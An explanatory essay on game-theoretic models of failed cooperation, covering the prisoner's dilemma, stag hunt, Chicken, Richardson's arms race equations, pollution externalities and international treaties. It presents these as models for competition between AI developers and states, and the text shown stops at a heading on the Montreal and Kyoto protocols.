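# Arms races and pollution dilemmas as models of failed cooperation between AI developers and states

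## When can everyone choose sensibly and all end up worse off?

In an arms race, rival states keep adding weapons because the others do, at great cost and often without becoming safer. Shared pollution is similar, because each factory or country saves money by emitting, but the pollution affects all of them. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose, can describe both in the same way. Writers on artificial intelligence have used both as models to explain why companies and states might develop AI faster than they would if they decided together.

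Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) class global pollution, deforestation, over-fishing and arms races as general-sum games in *Leading the Pack*, a paper on learning agents in groups of three to five. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss, so all can gain or all can lose. Chess, by contrast, is zero-sum. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two scores always add up to zero, so White can gain only at Black's expense and the players have nothing to bargain about. Two fishing fleets on the same sea do have something to bargain about. They compete for every fish, but if both overfish, the stock collapses and both lose, while if both hold back, both can go on fishing for decades. Souly and colleagues note that programs that learn the best reply to an opponent's past behaviour do well in zero-sum games such as chess, but in general-sum games they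 often end up with the outcome that is worst for everyone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists give each party a number, called a payoff, for each outcome. The payoff reflects everything the party cares about, which may include the welfare of others. The table below shows the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), with the row player's payoff first. For the two fleets, cooperating could mean keeping to a quota and defecting could mean ignoring it. Each fleet must choose without knowing what the other will do.

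| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other fleet keeps to the quota, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If it cheats, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better either way, which makes it the dominant choice. The other fleet faces the same numbers and also defects, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

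Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If one fleet returns to the quota by itself, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a fleet that cheats by itself raises its payoff from 3 to 5. A game like this is a social dilemma, in which individually sensible choices lead to an outcome worse for everyone than one they could reach together.

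Nobody here has miscalculated. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, so neither better intelligence about the rival nor an unenforceable promise would change its choice. The fleets can't escape the dilemma by taking turns at cheating, because 5 one year and 0 the next average 2.5, which is less than the 3 each gets when both cooperate. Axelrod's definition of the dilemma includes the condition that taking turns yields less than mutual cooperation.

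A standard measure of how much the players lose is the price of anarchy, the best achievable total welfare divided by total welfare in the worst equilibrium. Here the best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, so the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means there is no dilemma, at least if only total welfare matters.

### Stag hunt and Chicken

Rearranging the same four numbers gives two other games. Swapping the 5 and the 3, so that mutual cooperation yields 5 and defecting against a cooperator yields 3, produces a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each player now does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

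Mistrust is the obstacle to cooperation. A hunter who expects the partner to leave should leave too. With these payoffs, cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the partner cooperates exceeds one third. In a harsher version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so the hunter needs to be more than 75 percent confident that the partner will cooperate.

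Chicken is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 1 and 0 swapped. Mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers head straight at each other and neither swerves. Each player now does better to defect if the other yields, and to yield if the other defects. In the two stable outcomes, one player defects and gets 5 while the other yields and gets 1, so each wants the other to yield.

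| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting on a cooperator | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both defect | Both cooperate, or both defect | One defects, the other yields |
| Main obstacle | Temptation | Mistrust | Rivalry over who yields |
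| Price of anarchy | 3 | 5 | 1, or 1.8 if players randomise |

The formula counts only the worst equilibrium, so the stag hunt has the highest price of anarchy in the bottom row even though it is the easiest of the three games to get right. Chicken has a price of 1 because the total payoff is the same when only one player yields (5 + 1) as when both cooperate (3 + 3), and the total does not reflect how the payoff is divided. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, reports the same kind of tie in many of its Chicken games. But players who cannot settle who yields may end up gambling. If each yields with probability one third, neither can do better by changing their own odds. They then collide four times in nine and average about 1.67 each, which raises the price to 1.8.

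Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, sort the games by two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited. Players have only greed as a motive to defect in Chicken, only fear in the stag hunt, and both in the prisoner's dilemma.

Not everyone counts the stag hunt as a social dilemma. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a review of experiments on cooperation, excludes it because its good outcome is already an equilibrium, so individual and group interests do not conflict. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls the stag hunt and Chicken partial dilemmas, because cooperating in them does not always carry a personal cost. The wider usage seems more useful here, since two careful hunters who distrust each other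 can still end up with 1 each. The distinction still matters in practice, because cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, whereas in a stag hunt it can be enough to change what the players expect of each other.

These games differ in what happens when one player moves first and the other can see the move. In the stag hunt, the first hunter goes for the stag and the second has good reason to follow, which solves the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player will defect whatever the first has done, so moving first doesn't help. In Chicken, the first mover defects and the other gives way, so each side has reason to commit early.

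The fine needed to make cooperation the dominant choice also depends on the game. With these payoffs, defection must be fined more than 1 point in the stag hunt and more than 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken.

The remedy for a conflict depends on the order of the payoffs, but a short description often leaves that order open and so fits more than one game. Cobben and colleagues had a language model compare the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks with six basic games. The 604 entries that involved strategic interaction fitted three games each on average, though this figure probably overstates the ambiguity because the instructions encouraged multiple matches.

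### More than two players

The prisoner's dilemma extends easily to more than two players. In the version that Souly and colleagues use, a player gets 2 points for each other player who cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting, whatever the others do. Defecting is therefore the dominant strategy, but with five players, each gets 8 points if all cooperate and only 1 if all defect.

Many shared goods, however, depend on contributions reaching a threshold. A fishery may survive if enough fleets hold back and collapse if one fewer does. Souly and colleagues model this with a game in which each contributor gives up 3 and everyone receives 5 if enough players contribute. In their five-player version, at least three must contribute. If they do, each contributor ends up with 2 and each non-contributor with 5. If too few contribute, the contributors lose 3 and the others get nothing.

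Consider one player's choice. If fewer than two of the others pay, paying is a waste of 3. If three or more of them pay, the benefit will arrive anyway, and staying out brings 5 instead of 2. Paying makes sense only when exactly two others pay, because then the player's own contribution tips the balance and brings 2 instead of 0. So the game has one equilibrium in which nobody pays, with a total of 0, and ten others in which exactly three players pay, one for each possible trio, with a total of 16. Universal payment is not an equilibrium, and at a total of 10 it is not the best outcome either. (The price of anarchy has no finite value here, since the worst equilibrium is worth nothing.)

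Players trying to reach the good equilibria face a mix of obstacles from the two-player games. Below the threshold, they mistrust each other, as in a stag hunt. Near it, they face a Chicken-like quarrel over who must show restraint and who may free-ride, that is, benefit from others' restraint without showing any. Without some way to pick the three who will show restraint, self-interest favours showing none. A player should choose restraint only if the chance that doing so tips the balance is above 60 percent (3 divided by 5). If the four others all choose restraint independently and with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 37.5 percent.

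Adding players can make the threshold easier to reach. In a four-player version from Souly and colleagues, three players have to cooperate, and players who choose at random reach the threshold 31 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the five-player version. The difficulty depends on the share of the group that has to cooperate. In the extreme case, a single polluter can spoil a lake, so everyone has to cooperate. If ten residents each have an even chance of cooperating, the chance that any given resident's nine neighbors all cooperate is 1 in 512.

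A free-rider in the threshold game still leaves the contributors better off than if nobody had contributed. The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to a more harmful kind of defector, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a foul-dealer. If every state but one disarms, the holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma always has this feature, since a cooperator whose opponent defects gets 0, while each player gets 1 if both defect.

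### What repetition changes

In all of these games, each player makes a single all-or-nothing choice at the same time as the others. Leibo and colleagues object that real cooperation extends over time and comes in degrees, and that each side can partly see what the other is starting to do. Fleets meet again every season, so they can punish each other for earlier choices, which is impossible in a single round.

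Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. It can stand for the probability that there will be a next round or for the player's patience, and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose both fleets follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Against such a rival, a fleet that keeps cooperating collects 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − w) in all. A fleet that cheats collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

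w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, and at w = 0.5 the gain and the losses balance. If w is the probability of another round, 0.5 means the relationship lasts two rounds on average, which is not a demanding requirement.

The result holds only if the other side notices the defection. If a fleet can cheat for two seasons before anyone finds out, the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, and with five undetected seasons it rises to about 0.87. The victim must also still be able to retaliate. If one successful defection removes the rival from the game, the defector has nothing to lose in later rounds, and the calculation is the same as for a single round.

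For cooperation to last, the game must also have no final round that both players know in advance. In a known last round, neither player has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not quite behave this way. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, commented that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in practice play long games with a fixed end much like open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

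Permanent retaliation is a harsh rule, since one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat is milder: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move. Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, and tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, won. It won again against a larger field whose entrants had seen the first results. In a close replication twenty years later, however, it finished fourteenth of fifty, and how well any rule does depends heavily on which others it meets. Tit-for-tat's mildness also lets a rival alternate between defecting and cooperating, taking 5 and then 0, which is unprofitable only if w is at least two thirds.

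Repetition does not remove the bad outcome. The best reply to a rival that always defects is always to defect, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the players value the future. There are also many equilibria with some cooperation and some defection. Suppose players choose between only two rules, permanent retaliation and constant defection, and w is 0.9. Two retaliators get 30 each, and two constant defectors get 10 each. When a defector meets a retaliator, the defector gets 14 and the retaliator 9, which gives the payoffs the same order as in a stag hunt. A forum essay, *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, makes a related argument about everyday life: people who expect others to punish cooperation may do best to go along with the bad equilibrium. The more the future matters, the less trust players need to leave that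 equilibrium. At w = 0.9, permanent retaliation is the better choice if the rival has more than a one-in-seventeen chance of following it too. At w = 0.6, that chance has to be more than one in two.

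## Why does an arms race leave both sides worse off?

In an arms race, the size of the build-up matters as well as the decision to start it. During the First World War, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for how such build-ups grow. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations' place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics.

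### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms levels of two hostile countries. Richardson assumed that a country builds faster the more arms its rival has, and slows down as its own arms become a burden. A fixed grievance also pushes it to arm whatever the rival does. In symbols:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x grows. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, a and b measure the burden, and g and h are the grievances. Arms levels stop changing when both speeds are zero, which happens at

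x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The countries settle there only if kl is smaller than ab. Suppose the first country acquires one extra unit. The second eventually adds l/b units in response, and the first then adds (k/a) × (l/b) units in response to that. When kl is smaller than ab, this product is below 1, so each round is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. When kl is larger, each round is bigger than the last, and two countries with grievances arm without limit.

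The condition is easiest to see when the two countries are alike. If each has a burden of 1, a grievance of 1 and a reaction of k, the stable level is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. With no reaction, each country would hold 1 unit because of its own grievance. A reaction of 0.5 raises the level to 2. A reaction of 0.9 raises it to 10, and nine tenths of each arsenal then exists only because the two countries react to each other. At a reaction of 1 or more there is no stable level. Both countries keep adding arms, at a steady pace if the reaction is 1 and at an increasing pace if it is higher.

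The race also takes longer to level off when the reaction is close to the threshold. Two equally armed countries with a reaction of 0.5 cover half the remaining distance to the stable level in about 1.4 units of time, but with a reaction of 0.9 they take about 7. An observer could easily mistake the slower race for a runaway one.

Smith notes that a third country can destabilise two rivals that would otherwise reach a stable level of arms. If three countries each have a reaction coefficient of 0.6 towards each of the others, any two of them alone would stop at 2.5 units. With all three, each country's combined reaction to the other two is 1.2, and they arm without limit. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to an extended version of the model and finds that the equilibrium also becomes unstable once the delay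 passes a critical length.

In Richardson's model, countries react without making choices. He described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations include no goals or payoffs, so they can show arms levels rising but not that anyone would have preferred a different outcome.

### When states choose how much to arm

A simple example supplies the missing payoffs. Suppose a state gains 4 for every unit by which it leads its rival and loses 4 for every unit by which it trails. Its arms cost it half the square of their number. With x units against the rival's y, its payoff is

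4(x − y) − x²/2.

Another unit is always worth 4 to a state, while the cost of adding one rises with the size of its arsenal and reaches 4 when x = 4. The state therefore builds 4 units, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so neither gains a lead. Each ends up at −8, the cost of its arsenal, when both could have had 0 by not arming.

A state that builds 4 units while its rival builds none gets 8, and the rival gets −16. If both build 4, each gets −8, and if neither builds, each gets 0. These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each unit a state builds lowers its rival's payoff by 4, but the state does not consider that loss when deciding how much to build.

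An agreement can achieve most of the benefit without abolishing weapons. If both states stop at 2 units, each ends up at −2, three quarters of the way from −8 to 0. This limit also makes cheating less tempting than a total ban would. A state that secretly builds up to 4 units gains 2 under the limit, compared with 8 under a ban.

In this example, a state benefits just from having more arms than its rival. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) objects that prisoner's dilemma models leave out the option of using the weapons and ignore how weapons accumulate. In his model, two states decide in each period whether to build a unit and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has a large enough numerical advantage. If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none.

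The point at which both states stop building depends on how large an advantage an attacker needs. If an attacker needs two units for each of the defender's, both states stop at 2 units. If it needs 1.5, they stop at 3, and if it needs 1.1, they stop at 11. If equal numbers are enough for a successful attack, they never stop. In a more detailed version of the model, the stable level is also higher when states are worse at noticing that the other has started to build.

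These arms keep both states from attacking, but two states that could reliably promise not to attack would have the same peace without paying for weapons. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) examines a related model in which arms also influence how states settle their disputes. In that model, a state that pays for arms to deter an attack finds the existing peace less valuable. Fearon identifies this as the start of a feedback loop, because the rival then has more reason to fear an attack and needs more arms to prevent one.

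States do not always do worse as attack becomes easier, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024). In the paper's model, states do best when defense has a large advantage, because deterrence then takes few resources. As the advantage shifts to the attacker, their welfare first falls and then rises, so they do worst somewhere in the middle.

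### Arming out of fear

An arms race can begin even between states that, unlike those in these examples, do not want to get ahead or to conquer. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) observes that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping, for example, could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whereas bars on a householder's windows do not endanger the neighbors.

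Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right. Germany did aim its fleet at Britain, but the British overlooked that their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Jervis compares an arms race to a stag hunt, with mutual disarmament as the stag. The dilemma comes from each state's fear of being the only one to disarm, so it is milder for states that could survive a betrayal. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbors on several sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

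Misunderstanding makes the fear worse. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive may assume that its rival knows this too. If the rival objects or arms in response, the government takes the reaction as proof of hostile intent. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

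Jervis saw misunderstanding as an important cause of arms spirals, but later work showed that spirals can occur without it. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove that an arms race can be certain even when both states are rational and almost certainly prefer mutual restraint. Each state in their model knows its own burden from building new weapons, which can be financial, political or moral, but not its rival's.

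Suppose a state loses 10 if it holds back while its rival builds. Building costs a state anywhere from 0 to 8, with every amount equally likely, and brings a gain of 0.08 if the rival has held back. One state in a hundred has a cost below 0.08 and will build whatever its rival does. The other 99 would prefer that neither side built.

Even a 1 percent risk of losing 10 makes a state build arms if its cost of building is below about 0.18. Counting these states raises the chance that a rival builds to 2.2 percent. At that higher risk, states with slightly higher costs also build, which raises the chance to 3.8 percent and then to 5.7 percent. After fourteen such steps, every state builds. Each government can work through these steps before it decides, so this can happen without any government observing anything.

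Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this collapse the multiplier condition. For every possible cost c, the chance that a state's cost is at most c, multiplied by the loss from holding back alone, must be at least c. If that loss is 10, costs spread evenly from 0 to 8 meet the condition. If nearly all states instead had costs between 6 and 8, the reasoning would stop at the first step, because a 1 percent risk of losing 10 does not justify a cost of 6.

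The collapse also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knows one state's true costs, the chain of reasoning cannot start, and with aggressive states this rare, both sides almost always hold back. One government can therefore prevent the collapse by being open about its costs, if its rival believes what it sees.

### When talking helps

Governments might try to remove the doubt by talking, but each is better off if the other does not build, so each has reason to claim to be peaceful. If they all send the same message, nobody learns anything. Baliga and Sjöström still find an equilibrium in which unenforceable messages work. The equilibrium has three types of state and two messages, Dove and Hawk.

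Normal states, which have high costs, sincerely say Dove. Very tough states, which have the lowest costs and include those that always build, also say Dove, but they hope to find their rival unarmed. Fairly tough states, whose costs fall in between, say Hawk. If both states say Hawk, neither builds. If the messages differ, both build. If both say Dove, normal states hold back and very tough ones build.

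A fairly tough state gives up some chance of peace by saying Hawk, but it learns exactly what its rival will do, which matters more to it than to the others. This also breaks the chain that led to the collapse, because a normal state now knows that a state that says Dove is either normal or very tough. If very tough states are rare enough, the normal state can accept the risk, and the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

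The result depends on both sides treating the messages as meaningful, and there is always another equilibrium in which both ignore the messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk would not help. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany suspend battleship construction for 1913. Baliga and Sjöström count this as a sincere Dove message, which Germany answered with a hawkish one, and the race followed.

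### Do real arms races fit the models?

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the equations. Smith points out that spending could follow the same curve if each country's own arms industry pushed it up, or if both sides were responding to a third country. A better test is whether one side's spending responds to the other's.

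Evidence that rival countries respond to each other's arms spending has been hard to find. *Arms Race Modeling* uses a statistical method to test whether one side's spending influences the other's in twelve pairs of countries that researchers commonly describe as being in arms races. In most pairs, the two sides' spending was independent.

India and Pakistan offered some of the best evidence for Richardson's arms race model. According to Smith, their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed signs of a stable action-reaction pattern, but this seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Their nuclear buildups do not look like a simple race either. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded from missile data that Pakistan was building weapons to deter conventional attacks by India, while India was mainly trying to strengthen its deterrent against China.

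Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to estimate how the share of national income that a country spends on its military varies with its rivals' spending. After allowing for factors such as war, population and democracy, they found that the effect of rivals' spending was small and statistically insignificant. Spending by the wider set of countries that affect a state's security, mostly its neighbors, had a clear positive effect in a sample that left out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. This wider set includes the rivals, so the weak result for rivals' spending does not mean that states ignore them. Dunne and colleagues suggest that some states may want to keep up with their neighbors' latest equipment, whether or not they feel threatened.

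The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas went further and argued that each country's armaments follow from its own policies and institutions, so the picture of two sides reacting to each other is dubious or even false. The statistical results fit poorly with Richardson's equations, but they do not show whether states are in a dilemma. In the example where a lead is worth 4 per unit, each state builds 4 units regardless of what the other does. A researcher would find no reaction, even though both states would gain from a joint limit. A researcher would also find no reaction if two governments were arming only to please domestic industries, but those governments might not want a limit at all, and restraint by one would not tempt or reassure the other.

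### Two attempts to limit arms

When both sides would hold back if they trusted each other, inspection can replace some of the missing trust. Jervis argues that inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of future danger, although even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a government will not become aggressive later. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists poor intelligence, deliberate misrepresentation, and difficulty interpreting the other side's actions among the obstacles to slowing a race.

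The United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear test ban in 1963 that Baliga and Sjöström describe as successful. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance without inspectors. Underground tests were harder to identify, and the two governments could not agree on the on-site inspections needed to ban them, so the treaty left them out and both countries kept testing underground.

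The 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British one. It had no inspection system, and the British knew they could not easily assess Germany's real military strength. They decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk, but he had signed without intending to comply and later abandoned the agreement. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, he would be a "very tough" type who sent the peaceful message, "Dove". Inspectors might have given Britain earlier warning, but the British had also misjudged his aims. Jervis attributes this partly to their beliefs about the causes of the First World War, which inclined them to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement could satisfy.

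## How does a pollution dilemma work, and how does it differ from an arms race?

In an arms race, each side builds weapons with its rival in mind. Pollution is a by-product of something useful, such as making steel or heating homes, so a polluter can harm people without thinking about them.

Suppose five factories share a valley. Each gains 10 for every unit it emits, because it saves the cost of cleaner production, but the savings shrink as it emits more, which takes off half the square of its emissions. Each unit also does 1.5 of damage to every factory in the valley, including the one that emitted it. If a factory emits e and all five together emit E, its payoff is

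10e − e²/2 − 1.5E.

When the factory emits e units, one more unit brings it a benefit of 10 − e and does it 1.5 in damage, so it stops at 8.5 units, where the two are equal. Neither amount depends on what the others emit, so 8.5 is its best choice whatever they do. When all five emit 8.5, each has a net payoff of −14.875.

The factory has left out the damage to its four neighbors, which comes to 6 per unit. Economists call this uncounted harm to others an externality. If the five decided together, they would count the full damage of 7.5 per unit and emit 2.5 units each, for a payoff of +3.125 each. A charge of 6 per unit would lead them to the same choice without any agreement, and if they got the revenue back in equal shares, their payoffs would also be the same.

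A factory that cuts its emissions to 2.5 by itself loses 18, while each of the others gains 9. If all five have agreed on 2.5, a factory that goes back to 8.5 gains 18, and each of the others loses 9. The gap between what factories emit when they choose separately and what they would choose jointly widens with the number of polluters. Acting alone, each factory would emit 8.5 however many there are, but two factories would jointly choose 7 each, and seven or more would jointly choose to emit nothing.

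### When pollution accumulates

Carbon dioxide is a stock pollutant, meaning that it accumulates from past emissions and decays slowly, so it does most of its harm long after its release. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1992), in *International aspects of pollution control*, modelled countries that share such a stock and found that these countries pollute more when they cannot commit themselves in advance.

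De Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, sets out a version with n identical countries. At each moment a country gains βy − y²/2 from emitting y and loses γs²/2 from the stock s. The stock grows by everyone's emissions and shrinks by a fraction δ of itself, and countries discount the future at a rate r. If they decide together, the stock settles at

nβ(r + δ)/(n²γ + δ(r + δ)).

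If each country instead commits to its own fixed emissions plan, the n² in this formula becomes n, because each country counts only the damage to itself. With five countries, β = 10, γ = 0.01 and both rates at 0.1 a year, the stock settles at 37 under the joint plan and 143 under separate fixed plans.

Governments can, however, measure the stock and adjust their emissions. In the simplest equilibrium, where each country's emissions fall in a straight line as the stock rises, this adjustment increases pollution, and the stock settles at 180. With these numbers, one extra unit in the stock leads the other four countries to cut their combined emissions by about 0.08 a year, while natural processes remove 0.1. A country that adds a unit can therefore expect the others to offset it almost as fast as nature removes it. The unit then does less harm to the country that emits it, so every country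 emits more.

The same reaction puts a country that shows restraint at a disadvantage. *International Pollution Control* (Dockner and Van Long, 1991) explains that if one country drastically cuts its emissions, the stock of pollution falls and its neighbor responds by producing and emitting more.

Dockner and Van Long also found better equilibria, in which each country's emissions follow a curve as the pollution stock changes. In the best of them, each country emits more when the stock rises slightly above the target. A country that exceeds its share can then expect its neighbor to pollute more, so it no longer gains from the neighbor's restraint. Neither country has to track who cheated, because both respond only to the stock.

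This brings them closer to the joint optimum the more patient they are. For two countries with the same numbers as above, the joint optimum is 67, the best curve leads to 86 and the straight line to 106. If the discount rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the three figures become 43, 46 and 83.

This result is hard to use. As de Zeeuw notes, the countries can reach the best long-run stock only if they start above it, but not too far above. They also have to settle on matching curves out of infinitely many. Dockner and Van Long assumed identical countries with complete information, and they explicitly rejected the conclusion that governments could leave pollution to take care of itself.

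Some pollution stocks can also jump suddenly from a low level to a high one. In a lake model that de Zeeuw describes, farms release phosphorus into the water, and the sediment adds to the build-up once enough phosphorus has accumulated. If the natural outflow rate is 0.6, the stock jumps from 0.41 to 1.02 when the farms' total release passes about 0.102. The stock drops back only when the release falls below about 0.090. If the outflow rate is 0.5 or less, the lake stays polluted after the jump even if the farms stop releasing phosphorus completely.

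Farmers who follow separate fixed plans can get stuck with a polluted lake that they would have cleaned up if they had cooperated. Cooperation is therefore worth most when the lake is already in bad condition. If cooperation breaks down after the lake has recovered, the lake gets somewhat dirtier but does not return to its earlier polluted state.

### Does a shared resource always end in ruin?

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument that self-interest ruins shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and he saw private ownership or mutually agreed coercion as the solutions.

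The incentive Hardin described leads to overuse, but not necessarily to ruin. The five factories pollute far too much, yet each stops at 8.5 units. Ruin requires something more, such as a lake that suddenly shifts to a degraded state or fish that no longer reproduce.

Hardin's herdsmen also never talk to each other or make rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who did both. A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared alpine meadow than he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots every September and moved one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot had a strong reason to show up and would notice an intruder, so the rule needed hardly any separate policing.

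Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share several conditions. It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay. The rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. The monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities let the users make their own rules, and larger systems had layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

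Ostrom's cases show that ruin is not inevitable, though they cannot show how often communities succeed. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries. Hardin later accepted that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons.

Countries are in a harder position than villagers because no government stands above them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that local users work under a government that could at least step in, and that national legislation had given Alanya's fishing cooperative authority over such matters.

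### Why large treaties achieve little

According to a report by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, a country can take another to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot force that other country to appear or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. We can illustrate one of his models by treating the five factories as countries. Treaty members choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider emits 8.5, the amount that is best for itself.

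| Members | Emissions per member | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −14.875 | −74.375 |
| 2 | 7 | −13.75 | −10.375 | −58.625 |
| 3 | 5.5 | −10.375 | −1.375 | −33.875 |
| 4 | 4 | −4.75 | 12.125 | −6.875 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | – | 15.625 |

When a treaty has two members, a third country gets a payoff of −10.375 whether it joins or stays out, so it may as well join. A fourth would fall from −1.375 to −4.75 by joining, so it stays out. A treaty of all five would not last either, because a country that left would raise its payoff from 3.125 to 12.125, even after the other four punished it by relaxing their own limits from 2.5 to 4.

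The three-member treaty achieves 45 percent of the possible gain. In the FAO's example with ten countries and the same form of payoffs, the stable treaty still has three members, and it achieves 12 percent. The number three is specific to this form of payoffs, and under other assumptions that the FAO reports, a stable treaty can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. However, many countries join only when the possible gain is small.

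Barrett's 1998 paper explains this pattern with a simpler game. Suppose cooperating costs a country 4 and brings every country, including itself, 3. If five countries cooperate, each gets 11. If one then leaves, the other four still get 8 each by continuing, so they cannot credibly threaten to stop. Only a treaty between two countries is stable, because if one left, the other would lose 1 by continuing.

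Now suppose each country that cooperates loses 149 and gives every country, itself included, a gain of 1. A treaty of 150 countries can hold, because if one left, the other 149 would each net 0 by continuing to cooperate and might as well stop. Their threat to stop is credible because they have little to lose, as even the full treaty leaves each member only 1 better off.

Repeating the dilemma seems to make cooperation possible, as it did for the two fishing fleets. The FAO shows that with these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain full cooperation among any number of countries if each gives next year's payoff at least half the weight of this year's.

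Barrett objects that nobody would want to carry out the punishment. Permanent retaliation would leave each of the four loyal factories with a payoff of −14.875, when they could each get −4.75 by cooperating among themselves or 3.125 by forgiving the cheat. Diplomats can meet and renegotiate, so he counts a threat as credible only if those who have to carry it out would not jointly prefer to drop it.

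Barrett finds that large treaties are just as hard to sustain when the gains are large, even if every country complies with every treaty it signs. International law requires states to keep the treaties they sign, but they can choose not to sign. His models assume identical countries and focus on full cooperation, so they don't show how much a looser agreement could achieve.

### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

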